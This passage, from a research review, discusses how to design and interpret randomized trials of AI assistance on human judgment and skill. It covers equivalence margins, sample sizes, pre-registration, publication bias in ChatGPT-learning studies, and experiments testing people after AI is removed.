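(difference − margin) / standard error ≤ −1.645

If the result meets both conditions, researchers can treat the two groups as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests is one-sided and allows a 5% error rate.

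Suppose the margin is 2.4 cases in a hundred, or 0.2 standard deviations. A negative difference means that nurses who used the assistant did worse. None of these three results is significantly different from zero:

| Nurses per group | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | −2.8 to 2.8 | Neither a loss nor a gain that matters is ruled out |
| 429 | −1.2 | −2.5 to 0.1 | A gain is ruled out, but a loss is not |
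| 429 | −0.4 | −1.7 to 0.9 | The groups are practically equivalent |

In the last row the standard error is 0.82, so the two test statistics are 2.0/0.82 = 2.4 and −2.8/0.82 = −3.4, and the result passes both tests. The smaller trial could not have passed both, even with an observed difference of exactly zero, because its interval is 5.6 cases wide and the margins are only 4.8 apart.

Lakens calculates that 80% power for this margin requires 429 people per group, assuming the assistant has no effect. If it actually lowers nurses' scores by 0.8 cases, the power falls to about 61%. A hospital that only wants to rule out harm can use the first of the two tests, which requires about 310 nurses per group.

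### Choosing the margin

Almost any tool will look safe if the margin is wide enough. When researchers have no better basis for choosing a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, that is 0.41 standard deviations. For the nurses, this approach would mean calling a loss of five correct cases in a hundred negligible because the hospital couldn't afford a bigger trial. A margin chosen this way shows how large a loss the study can rule out, but it doesn't establish that smaller losses are safe.

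A better way to choose the margin is to start from the consequences. Suppose a hospital sorts 50,000 patients a year, and its assistant is unavailable for 1% of them. If staff working without it misjudged 2.4 more cases in every hundred, they would misjudge about 12 more patients a year. An ambulance service that handles as many patients but loses its connection for 20% of them would misjudge about 240 more, so it needs a much narrower margin. Tomek and colleagues accept that people will disagree about margins, and ask researchers to state and justify their choice so that others can challenge it.

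Even fairly large studies can be inconclusive. In Trattner's study of AI fact-checkers, 474 people returned after a median of eight days to judge new claims without AI. The difference between the answer-first and evidence-first groups was not quite statistically significant (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00), but the study also did not show that the groups were equivalent within five percentage points.

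### Dropout, baseline scores and repeated tests

The figures so far are for people who finish the study. If 80% of nurses stay until December, researchers must recruit 490 per group to test 392. Trattner points out that 392 is only the expected number, so a trial that needs a guaranteed minimum should recruit more. The figures also don't allow for contamination, which can multiply them again.

When clinicians are the clusters, losing clinicians raises the required sample size more than losing the same share of patients. The treatment-failure trial needs 227 clinicians per group if no one drops out. It needs 257 if a fifth of each clinician's 90 patients drop out, and 284 if a fifth of the clinicians leave and all their patients' data are lost.

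Replacing lost participants restores the size of the groups but not the balance between them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment with three kinds of AI support and a group without AI. The researchers planned for 85 people in each group but had to exclude 209 of 551 participants, 143 of them from the group without AI. They stopped assigning people fully at random and kept recruiting until every group had at least 85. But as in the first fraction experiment, the people left in the group without AI had been selected more strictly than those in the other groups.

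Baseline scores can greatly reduce the required sample. If nurses' January and December scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the January score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the 392 nurses per group fall to about 200. Comparing how much each group improved multiplies the sample by 2(1 − r) instead. That gives about 235 per group with a correlation of 0.7, but about 550 with a correlation of 0.3, which is more than the study would need if it ignored the January test. The correlation is likely to be weaker when the tests are short or a year apart, so adjustment is the safer method.

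Repeated tests at the end help less, because the same person tends to get similar scores. Averaging three tests whose scores correlate at 0.7 reduces the number of nurses needed from 392 to about 314. Averaging also changes what the study estimates. If the researchers spread the tests over the year, the average could hide a loss that appeared only in the last few months.

### Why interactions need far larger samples

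An interaction is a difference between effects, such as a year with the assistant harming new nurses more than experienced ones. Suppose half the nurses in each group are new, and the assistant lowers new nurses' scores by 0.3 standard deviations and experienced nurses' scores by 0.1. The average effect and the difference between the two effects are both 0.2, but detecting the difference takes four times as many nurses, about 1,570 per group. This is because each effect is estimated from half as many people, which doubles the variance (the square of the standard error), and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. If the losses were 0.25 and 0.15, the difference would be half as large, and the trial would need about 6,280 nurses per group.

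A study can therefore be large enough for one purpose and far too small for another. *Bloom* (2025), an experiment on using a language model to help people change their behaviour, had 54 participants. They improved over time by 0.59 to 0.75 standard deviations, which the study could detect. The differences between its two groups were only about 0.2, far below the minimum detectable effect of about 0.76 that the formula gives for groups of 27. The study had even less power to detect whether the groups changed at different rates.

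Detecting an interaction takes fewer participants when one of the factors varies within each person. The experiment with 85 people per group was designed to detect whether the effect of AI support depended on the type of item and on whether the AI was right. Its estimated power with 340 people was 82%, partly because every participant judged items of each kind. A one-year trial could use the same approach to find out whether nurses who have used the assistant do worse mainly on cases the AI gets wrong. Each nurse would judge both cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, so most of the differences between nurses would cancel out. This approach would not reduce the number of nurses needed to find out whether new nurses lose more skill than experienced ones, because each nurse belongs to only one of those groups.

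## Pre-registration and what must be fixed in advance

A sample-size calculation assumes that researchers will run one test, chosen before they see the data. A long trial gives them many to choose from. Suppose the hospital records three outcomes for each nurse (correct decisions, Brier score and missed emergencies) and tests everyone without AI on the day it removes the assistant, two weeks later and three months later. The researchers could include every nurse or exclude those who rushed. They could compare the AI group with nurses who did their ordinary work, or with nurses who also practised on cases with feedback. These choices make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible tests of whether the assistant changed the nurses' judgment.

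If it changed nothing, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

The real figure is lower because the tests share many of the same nurses, and a nurse who gets more cases right by luck will usually have a better Brier score too. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 55%, and at 0.8 it would be about 27%.

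Researchers can do this without meaning to. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that just looking at the data can influence the choice of analysis. A researcher surprised by the December scores may notice that six nurses finished in four minutes and remove them. If the scores had come out as she expected, she might never have checked how long the nurses took.

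The simplest correction for running 36 tests divides the 5% threshold by 36, which gives 0.14%. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would then take about 816 nurses per group instead of 392. If the researchers name one primary test in advance, they avoid needing the larger sample and can still report the other 35 tests as exploratory.

Pre-registration is a public, dated record of hypotheses, outcomes and planned analyses that researchers make before they see the data. It lets readers check which tests the researchers chose in advance. In the Kenyan clinic trial, the registered primary outcome showed no clear benefit, but experts' ratings improved. Without registration, the researchers could have presented the ratings as the main result.

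### What to decide before the first nurse starts

The table gives examples of rules for the hospital trial.

| Decision | A rule the hospital could register | What researchers could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary comparator | Nurses doing the same job without AI | Pick the group that makes the assistant look best or worst |
| Outcome and delay | Correct decisions on new cases, two weeks after removal | Report whichever measure or date shows a difference |
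| Smallest effect of interest | 2.4 cases in a hundred, as the equivalence margin | Call a loss negligible after seeing its size |
| Exclusions | Only nurses who fail a check before assignment | Drop inconvenient scores |
| Dropouts | Adjust for January scores, then test other assumptions about the missing nurses | Choose the assumption that gives the preferred answer |
| Model updates | Allow them at work, but use one fixed version in assisted tests | Discard the months before or after an upgrade |
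| AI use | Any tool that suggests an answer, including AI search summaries | Reclassify controls as users, or users as controls |

The rule for AI use needs a numerical cut-off as well as a definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of counting people as compliant if they use the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. A nurse who used the assistant for 70% of her patients would not count as compliant under that rule, but would if the cut-off were 50%. Changing the cut-off after the final test could change the estimated effect of use.

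Researchers should also register when they will stop the trial. If they test the accumulated results every three months and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive over a year rises from 5% to about 13%.

A pre-registered exclusion rule can still bias a comparison. The first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues excluded people based on practice scores that the AI had raised, and registering that rule would not have made the groups comparable. *Principles and Guidelines* includes performance thresholds among the exclusions that researchers may specify in advance, so researchers who follow it should apply those thresholds only to performance measured before participants are assigned to groups.

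It also asks researchers to list possible harms in advance, including skill loss and over-reliance, and to measure them the same way in both groups. Otherwise, a supplier testing only whether work gets faster would have no reason to include an unassisted test.

### Changing the plan during the year

During a year-long study, a hospital may close a ward or the supplier may withdraw the AI model. Researchers can prepare for some of these changes with conditional rules, such as naming the replacement model in advance. For any other change, they need to keep the original plan public and publish a dated amendment beside it that states what changed, why, and which results they had already seen.

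*Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks rather than people, is an example of disclosing changes to a registered plan. Its researchers registered the plan on 19 April and amended it three days later. They reported dropping one of their three AI models and cancelling a check by human reviewers, and they withdrew the claims that depended on that check. They discovered two further problems with benchmark audits after the original registration, and labelled every analysis that followed those discoveries as exploratory.

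An amendment is most credible if nobody making the decision has compared the groups. If the hospital changes its primary outcome in June, when only an independent statistician knows the interim results, those results can't have influenced the choice. If it makes the change after the December test, readers have to trust its reasons. In that case *Principles and Guidelines* calls for both the original and the modified analysis.

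*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) offers a statistical correction for some late changes. It treats an unplanned analysis as one that researchers might have reported only because of what they saw, and adjusts the p-value for that selection. In the simplest case, a team reports an extra test only if its p-value is below 0.05. If there is no true effect, the p-values that pass this filter are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so 80% of them would be 0.04 or smaller. A reported value of 0.04 is therefore corrected to 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. A reported value of 0.001 becomes 0.02, which is still fairly strong evidence. To use the correction, researchers must describe how they decided what to report, which may be hard to do honestly after the fact.

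### Does pre-registration work?

Pre-registration seems to work when the plan is detailed. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 economics journals. Registration alone showed no sign of reducing p-hacking, which means making choices about the data or analysis that push a result past the significance threshold. This was often because the registration had no analysis plan or too little detail to constrain the researchers. Trials registered with a full analysis plan showed less p-hacking and less publication bias.

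The results in psychology are less encouraging. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. Neither comparison was randomized, and researchers who choose to pre-register may have been more careful anyway.

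Many plans are also hard to check. Claesen and colleagues examined 38 early plans from *Psychological Science*. They set aside four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, and seven because basic details were missing, usually the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the researchers had not fully disclosed. Some deviations were trivial, but 12 studies had undisclosed changes to their exclusion rules and 13 to their analysis. Either kind of change can alter a result. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers it assessed for adherence had followed their plans or disclosed every deviation.

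These failures could persist because reviewers seldom compare a paper with its plan line by line. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for making that comparison. Researchers can help by copying the registered rules into a table in the paper, next to what they did.

Registered reports provide a stronger check. A journal reviews the plan before the study begins and, if it accepts the plan, commits to publishing the study whatever the result. In an earlier comparison cited by van den Akker and colleagues, 44% of registered reports in psychology had a positive result for their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of the gap may be because researchers use registered reports for ideas they are less sure of.

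The format particularly suits a year-long AI trial because reviewers can object to the comparator while the hospital can still change it. A finding that the assistant made no difference would also be published. But peer review delays the start, and meanwhile more nurses will begin using AI on their own.

### The 2026 guidelines and the stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines* is an attempt at a common standard for randomized trials of how AI affects people. It sets out 33 guidelines under five principles:

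- Construct validity: the outcome measures what researchers say it measures.
- Internal validity: access to AI caused the difference.
- External validity: researchers say which people, tasks and AI systems the result applies to.
- Statistical conclusion validity: the data are strong enough to support the claim.
- Transparency, repeatability and verification: others can see what the researchers did and check whether the result holds up.

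A trial can do well on one principle and badly on another. For example, the hospital could randomize perfectly and still learn little about judgment if it scored only how complete the nurses' notes were.

The guidelines' most contentious recommendation is a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. The argument for it is that early false positives set bad precedents in a new field. If 1,000 trials each had 80% power and 100 of them tested real effects, the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the significant results would be wrong. A threshold of 0.005 would produce four or five false positives, and about 5% of the significant results would be wrong.

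That calculation assumes researchers can recruit the larger samples. If the hospital can recruit only 392 nurses per group, its chance of missing a real loss of 0.2 standard deviations rises from 20% to 50%. In a study of whether an assistant erodes nurses' skill, missing a real loss may do more damage than a false alarm that a second trial could correct.

A strict threshold also doesn't protect against bias. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the first fraction experiment has a p-value below 0.001 and passes easily, although its exclusion rule may have produced much of the gap. The second experiment was larger and had fairer exclusions, but its p-value is about 0.02, so it fails. A reader who relied on the threshold would accept only the weaker study.

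The guidelines soften the cut-off by recommending exact p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals, along with graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong". Their advice to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when better evidence is lacking, which they describe as conservative, is harder to defend. A trial planned for 0.3 at the stricter threshold needs about 296 people per group, but it would have only a 35% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. For lasting effects on judgment, it would be better to plan for the smallest effect that matters and use a threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error would be.

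The guidelines' authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and that some teams will find them demanding.

Medical researchers already have two related standards. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol researchers write before a trial, including the AI system's intended use, its input data, how people will interact with it and how the trial will handle model updates. CONSORT-AI covers the published report and adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomized trials, such as the algorithm's version and the source of its training data. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to attach a completed copy of one of these checklists, but notes that both assume clinical outcomes and an intervention that stays the same. Neither checklist requires a hospital to test its nurses without the assistant, so the hospital would have to add that test to its own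 protocol.

### Publication bias in research on ChatGPT and learning

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Suppose an AI tool improves test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and 100 research teams each test it on 50 students per group. About 17 will find a significant improvement. If journals publish only those 17, the average published effect will be about 0.50 standard deviations, and pooling the studies in a meta-analysis won't remove the exaggeration.

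Research on ChatGPT in education shows how far such problems can spread, though it concerns learning rather than decision quality. In May 2025, Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.87 standard deviations. Six days later, František Bartoš and colleagues posted a reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. After correcting for publication bias, they found much smaller effects and no remaining evidence of a benefit. A separate critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, reported many mistakes in the data taken from the original studies. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026, after other researchers had cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

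Some of the underlying studies could not have answered the question. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked the studies in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis and in another by Deng and colleagues, which had reported an overall gain of 0.70. Both groups clearly had similar teaching methods, the same practice and the same time to learn in only six of the 63 comparisons used by Deng and colleagues. Most of the others left out details, and 43 would pass if the missing information were favourable. In seven comparisons, students could use ChatGPT during the final test, so their scores reflected assisted performance. One of the articles Wang and Fan pooled was itself a meta-analysis.

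Bartoš and co-authors then examined the wider field in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, using 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. After correction, the average effect was 0.20 (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.32), about a third of the uncorrected figure. The effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9, so the average is little help in predicting the effect of any particular use of AI.

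An effect can remain after correcting for publication bias and p-hacking. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) applied a wide range of these corrections to research on school closures and still found a learning loss of about 0.12 standard deviations, or 30% of a school year.

The method used to check for publication bias matters. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found that smaller studies reported larger effects for two of its three kinds of outcome, a common sign of publication bias. It still concluded that its main findings were safe, partly because 4,583 unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to overturn one of them. That number indicates whether the average effect would remain statistically significant, but not how much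 publication bias has inflated it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis updated every two months. The November version covers 37 studies and finds a gain of 0.52 (0.32 to 0.72), with no evidence of publication bias. Its narrower subject and closer vetting may explain why the result is more favourable than that for the whole field. The gains were larger when AI supplemented a teacher's instruction than when it replaced it, which may be partly because students got extra help that the control group didn't.

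Research on decisions may have a similar problem, since Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains in smaller experiments. Small experiments might show larger effects for other reasons, such as closer supervision. If researchers registered every trial at the start, reviewers could find the ones that were never published and ask for their results.

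## Experiments that give people AI and then take it away

To find out what AI use does to people's own judgment, researchers have to take the AI away and test them. Several randomized experiments have done this. In some, people who had used AI did worse without it than people who had never had it. Others found no difference, and in one, medical students got better at spotting cancer. Most of these experiments measured learning rather than decision quality, and most tested people right after using the AI.

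### Better practice, worse tests

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then students practised problems and took a closed-book exam. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups. One group practised with books and notes. The second also had an open chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a guided tutor built on the same model. The tutor's instructions contained the correct solutions, common mistakes and a direction to give hints instead of answers.

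| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points, calculated from the published standard error. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged, with an interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 2. The paper's 2025 title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, reflects this difference between the two tools.

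When the researchers asked the open chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. Teachers had paired each exam problem with a similar practice problem, so if students had learned faulty methods from the chatbot, they should have done worst on the exam problems whose practice versions it most often got wrong. The chatbot's flawed reasoning sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. A more accurate model would probably raise practice scores further, but students who copied its answers would still miss out on practice.

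The study is strong evidence that practising with a chatbot that gives answers can leave students worse at solving similar problems shortly afterwards than practising with books. It doesn't show whether the gap lasts, because each exam was in the same session as the practice.

Students with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. The game experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) had a similar result. AI improved people's play but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. They still rated their success in those rounds higher than the control group rated its own. Players who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people), perhaps because weaker players let it do more of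 the work. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people also performed better with AI than they later did on their own.

Adults learning at work can have the same problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives more detail on the experiment in which 52 software developers coded with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library new to them. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write all the code. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, with an interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. That is 15 percentage points, although the paper also gives it as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

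The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them unaided, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. The experiment shows that AI help can reduce what developers learn from a new task, but it didn't test their decisions.

The pilot studies illustrate two problems from earlier sections, noncompliance and unreliable estimates from small samples. In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment service that allowed screen recording. The last pilot, with 20 people, found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations. They suspected that this was inflated and planned the main study for a gap half that size. The main study found a gap of 0.74 standard deviations.

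### A test six weeks later

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui waited much longer before testing people. He randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to study topics in artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or without AI. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation. About 45 days after the study period, 85 of them took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a gap of 11 points (roughly 4 to 18) or 0.68 standard deviations (0.24 to 1.12).

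The ChatGPT group had also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. After Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5. He gives an interval of 1.9 to 11.1 points for the adjusted gap, but the standard errors he reports for the two groups imply a wider one that just reaches zero. The adjustment also undoes the randomization, since having ChatGPT affected how long people studied. Students who studied for five hours with ChatGPT may have been unusually keen or found the topic unusually hard.

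Barcaui's experiment can't support his conclusion that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, because he didn't test what students knew at the end of the two weeks. His forgetting curves start both groups at 100% by assumption. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and forgotten at the same rate as the other group. Each student was also responsible for only one topic, but the test covered all of them, so the scores may partly reflect what students learned from each other's presentations or already knew.

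Nearly 30% of the students missed the test. The numbers were similar in each group, but the groups may have lost different kinds of students. Barcaui didn't check whether the control group avoided AI, though any AI use there would normally have made the gap smaller. The result is fairly good evidence that students allowed to use ChatGPT freely will know less several weeks later, perhaps partly because they study less. An employer might accept that in return for the hours saved, if staff can look up what they have forgotten.

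### When AI help left people better off

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions directly. Master's students in medical sciences at a Chinese teaching hospital, who had never learned to read scans, judged whether lung growths in past patients were cancerous. The right answers came from tissue tests or three years of follow-up. The AI outlined each growth, listed features such as its size and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 83% of the 30 test scans.

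All the students attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. The first experiment randomly varied whether AI served as a tutor, with the instructor using its output in the workshop, and whether it served as a tool, with students seeing its output while they judged the test scans. The 336 students had these average accuracies:

| | No AI during the test | AI during the test |
|---|---|---|
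| Workshop without AI | 68% | 75% |
| Workshop with AI | 71% | 81% |

The first column shows the workshop's effect on later unassisted accuracy, a gain of 3 points (0 to 6). But students taught with AI caught a share of the cancers that was about 5 percentage points smaller (0 to 10). They were more accurate overall only because they raised fewer false alarms. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up, their decisions may have been worse.

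The second experiment found a larger benefit. Everyone judged the last 15 scans without AI. Students who had seen the AI's output on the first 15 got 88% of the last 15 right, compared with 78% for students who had never had AI, a gain of 10 points (6 to 14). They also caught more cancers. A third group, whose workshop had included the AI's outlines and probabilities but not its list of features, got 82%.

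The AI's output probably worked like an answer key that was usually right. The control students judged the same first 15 scans, but He and colleagues don't mention giving them any feedback. If the control students had learned the correct diagnosis after each scan, they might have improved as much or more. The experiment shows that beginners can learn from an AI's judgments, at least for the next 15 cases.

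He and colleagues also examined whether students made the same mistakes. They drew random groups of three and took the majority answer on each scan, then calculated how accurate the groups would have been if the students' errors had been independent. For the scans that everyone judged without AI, the results were:

| | One student | Group of three | Group of three with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
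| No AI | 78% | 82% | 87% |
| AI on the first 15 scans | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| AI in the workshop only | 82% | 86% | 92% |

Using the AI did not make the students' remaining errors more alike. Their groups gained five of the eight points they would have gained if their errors had been independent, compared with four of nine for groups of students who never had AI. After the workshop with AI, groups gained only four of ten. He et al. suggest that students who used the AI themselves each developed their own rules for reading scans. But the students never worked together in these groups, and if they had discussed the scans, they might have persuaded each other of the wrong answer.

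In *Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), Karny and colleagues gave people AI help at different points in a decision-making game. The help improved their immediate performance, and the researchers detected no loss of skill and no carryover into learning. This is a reason not to assume that AI help does harm in every task, but it doesn't rule out a loss large enough to matter.

### Advice about people's own lives

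The UK AI Security Institute ran a larger trial on decisions people were making in their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a sample of 2,302 people matched to the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a question on health, work or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

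In the advice groups, 75.6% said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. More than 60% did so even when an AI grader rated the advice high-stakes. The researchers also randomized whether the chatbot had personal information about the user. Giving the chatbot this information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice groups' well-being at follow-up was about the same as the control group's (a difference of −0.02 on a combined score, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04).

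The trial doesn't show whether people made good decisions. Someone who took the chatbot's advice to change jobs may have chosen well or badly, and might have made the same choice anyway. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so there is no comparison with thinking alone or asking a friend. People who said they had followed the advice were more likely to say it had made them feel better, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies.

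The strongest conclusion is that many people report acting on a chatbot's personal advice weeks after one conversation. To study decision quality, researchers could ask people before the conversation what they intend to do, add a group that works through the problem alone, and have experts judge the choices. They would also need a separate test without AI to measure any effect on people's own judgment.

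### Few hours of use and few delayed tests

The table lists these experiments roughly in order of how long people used the AI. It also includes three from earlier sections: the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, the fact-checking study described by Trattner, and the four-week misinformation study by Rani and colleagues.

| Study | People | Time with AI | Delay before the test | Compared with | Result without AI |
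|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 667 recruited online | Under 15 minutes | None | Practice without AI | 0.20 standard deviations lower (0.03 to 0.36) |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | 20 minutes | 2–3 weeks (survey only) | Talking to AI about hobbies | Not tested |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Up to 35 minutes | None | Same tasks without AI | 15 points lower (about 4 to 27) |
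| Karny and colleagues | Players of a decision game | Part of one task | None | AI at other points in the task | No loss detected |
| He and colleagues, second experiment | 240 medical students | 15 scans | None | 15 scans without AI | 10 points higher (6 to 14) |
| Trattner | 474 US adults | One session | About 8 days | Another version of the AI | Odds ratio 0.79 (0.62 to 1.00) |
| Rani and colleagues | 67 adults | Three 40-minute sessions | 2 weeks | Their own earlier scores | 6.8 points lower (15.3 lower to 1.7 higher) |
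| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Nearly 1,000 students | Four practice periods | None | Practice with books | 5 points lower (about 1 to 10) |
| Barcaui | 85 students tested | About 3 hours over 2 weeks | 45 days | Study without AI | 11 points lower (about 4 to 18) |

Nobody in these experiments used the AI for more than a few hours. A nurse who used an assistant for an hour a day would pass that total within a week or two. Only three of the studies tested people without AI after a week or more, and only Barcaui's compared them with a group that was supposed to work without AI throughout. Contractor and Reyes also retested their students after about a week, but they too studied learning after brief use.

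*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' usage records cover far more people, but they only show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that AI does harm only when it gives people answers instead of guidance. The school experiment supports this, since its open chatbot lowered exam scores and its guided tutor had no clear effect. But the tutor had also been given the correct solutions, so the two tools differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they revealed. The analysis of the chatbot's errors suggests that revealing answers mattered more than inaccuracy.

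Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings seem to support the same explanation. Developers who only asked the AI conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, and those who had it write all the code averaged 39%. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it averaged 86%. But each group had only two to seven people, and they chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious developers may have asked better questions.

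The medical students' results complicate this explanation, because they improved after seeing what were practically answers. What an answer teaches probably depends on the task. The solution to one algebra problem may not help much with the next if the student doesn't understand the method. A scan marked as probably cancerous is an example of what cancer looks like, which helps with later scans. The medical students also kept making their own judgments. In the first experiment, they disagreed with the AI on about two-thirds of the scans it got wrong and on 16% to 23% of those it got right.

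The form of the explanation may matter too. Trattner cites an experiment on recommending exercises in which explanations that contrasted options improved people's immediate unassisted performance more than one-sided explanations did.

Differences in what the control groups did may explain at least as much. Barcaui's controls studied 2.6 hours longer than the ChatGPT group, and Shen and Tamkin's had to fix their own errors. In both cases, AI replaced work that people would have learned from. The control students reading lung scans apparently had no way to find out whether they were right, so the AI gave the other group information that ordinary practice did not. An assistant may therefore harm learning more where people would otherwise get good practice, and help it more where they rarely find out about their mistakes.

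This might also explain why customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their AI assistant stopped working. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests that they learned by adapting the AI's suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. Tsipursky presents this as a hypothesis, since the studies did not compare these possible causes in a randomized experiment.

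How long people use AI might also matter, but we can't tell from current research. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions. This is weak evidence that length makes no difference, because such comparisons have little statistical power.

### From learners to experienced professionals

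Most participants in these experiments were new to what they were tested on, so they had little skill to lose. Liu and colleagues' participants had presumably learned fractions long before, but used the AI for only a few minutes. None of the experiments measured loss of skill in people with years of practice.

The findings apply most directly to trainees. A junior doctor who relies on an assistant from the first day is also learning by doing the work, and may miss practice that earlier doctors had. Even so, a quiz score only roughly predicts how well someone will make decisions about patients.

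They also apply to experienced people who are learning something new. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The control group scored higher on average at every level of experience, but only four people had less than four years. An experienced nurse who learns a new treatment protocol with an AI assistant's help might also learn it less well.

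*Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group consultants did data science tasks outside their usual work. Those with generative AI did better than those without it. According to Shen and Tamkin, the improvement did not last once the consultants no longer had the AI. This loss isn't deskilling, because the consultants had never acquired the skills themselves.

The learning experiments are weak evidence about whether AI harms or improves skills that people already have. An established skill would probably fade through months of missed practice, which a 35-minute task can't reproduce. Experienced people may also be better at recognizing bad advice. But they have less to learn from an AI's examples, so the medical students' gains may not carry over to them either. He and colleagues caution that their results may differ for experts.

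Direct evidence on experienced professionals is scarce. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, a parallel from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on clinicians' skills after AI exposure in only one study, the colonoscopy study mentioned at the start.

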